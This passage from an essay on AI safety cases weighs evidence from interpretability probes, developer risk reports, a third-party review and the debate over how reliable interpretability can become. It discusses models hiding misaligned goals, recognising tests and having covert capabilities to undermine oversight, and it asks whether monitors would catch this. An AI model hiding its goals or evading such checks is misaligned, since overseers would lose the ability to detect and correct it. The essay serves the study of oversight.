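Developers currently use interpretability as one of several sources of evidence. In October 2025, Anthropic called complete arguments that a model is safe "uncharted territory for the field" and released a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how six months of work and information from hundreds of people produced a 60-page report covering nine routes to catastrophe. Researchers had expected to argue separately that a model was incapable of harm, that it had no harmful aims, or that safeguards would contain it, but Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models.

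In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to assess a model definitively by studying it in isolation. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught misaligned goals active in many contexts, but didn't expect it to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers hadn't studied. A uniform bound on approximation error would not fill this gap, because the researchers had no activations from those contexts.

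In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, partly because the model might recognise tests. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not specified how often, or in what way, the model would have to misbehave for this to count as evidence of dangerous goals. An argument with a fixed probe threshold would at least have a clear condition for failure.

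Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, calls this the most important claim. Several of the others rely on the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, which works only if models can't hide misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

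Internal readouts could help here because they don't depend on what a model writes. But a clean probe result supports the claim only if the probe would have detected the hidden behaviour. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

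### Confidence in the whole argument

An argument that needs all of its premises is less certain than any one of them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through seven components of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events.

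By the same calculation, the auditor's five premises would each need about 99% confidence. A sketch with a 1% chance of failure only just meets this standard, but at ε = 0.08, lengthening it from 19,700 rows to about 26,000 reduces that chance to one in a million. No similar adjustment exists for the claim that F contains the right readout or the claim that the readout tracks behaviour. If the auditor has only 80% confidence in one of those claims, a better sketch can't raise confidence in this argument above 80%.

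Barrett and colleagues note that their calculation assumes the claims are independent and must all be true. Confidence can be higher if a safety case has several different arguments for the same conclusion, so that the others can still hold if one fails.

Bounds on approximations also fit a newer proposal for safety cases. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI tools can produce convincing safety documents that nobody properly understands. They want developers to list the simplifications in an argument and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. By this standard, whether a sketch is good enough depends on the decision, as the example with a margin of 0.09 illustrates.

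They also want decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the argument, and to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. The unexplained part of an activation would belong in that record, along with a limit on its effects. The proposal is at an early stage. In one trial, researchers played roles at a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent. They designed tests of decision-makers' understanding but had not yet tried them on anyone.

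### Criticism from safety engineering

Safety engineers object more broadly that arguments about AI models rely too heavily on failing to find problems at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They want a safety case to begin with a list of hazards and to guide decisions until the system is retired. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision someone has already made.

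Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published cybersecurity template that supports a claim with evidence but omits the argument connecting them. Citing a deception probe that detected nothing as proof that a model is honest would have the same flaw. The five premises supply the missing argument, but the broader objection still applies, since the monitor would only detect a hazard that the developer should have tried to prevent. Developers could use readouts earlier, for example to compare training methods and reject one that makes a hazardous concept more active.

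A random sketch keeps its accuracy guarantee when the developer retrains the model, provided the training didn't depend on Π. But the probes may stop working, so after each retraining the developer would have to test again whether they detect the hazard and track behaviour.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) believes no one can yet build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than today's. It recommends sketching particular arguments to learn what such cases would need. An argument from readouts could be one of these sketches.

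### How reliable interpretability can become

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has much higher hopes for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he calls working out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance", and he wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A common reason for such optimism is that a deceptive model can easily imitate good behaviour, but disguising its internal computations would be much harder.

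Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to regard interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He has since argued, in a personal capacity, that people who hold this view apply a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability, which has its own serious problems, including superposition and the errors of its best tools. He expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without major breakthroughs. He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

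Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts are partly compatible, because a tool that detects nine problems out of ten detects most of them but falls far short of 99.9%. Nanda also acknowledged that the strongest claim he was criticising was not one Amodei had explicitly made. They differ more over how much to expect from future research, and Nanda is reluctant to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

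A uniform guarantee would address one of Nanda's concerns, the error that an approximation adds to a known readout. It would not help with concepts that no readout captures. He recommends combining interpretability with other methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and testing it with tempting opportunities to misbehave. If two methods each miss 10% of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. A third independent method with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%, which meets the 99.9% standard. But if all three fail on the same cases, they still miss 10%.
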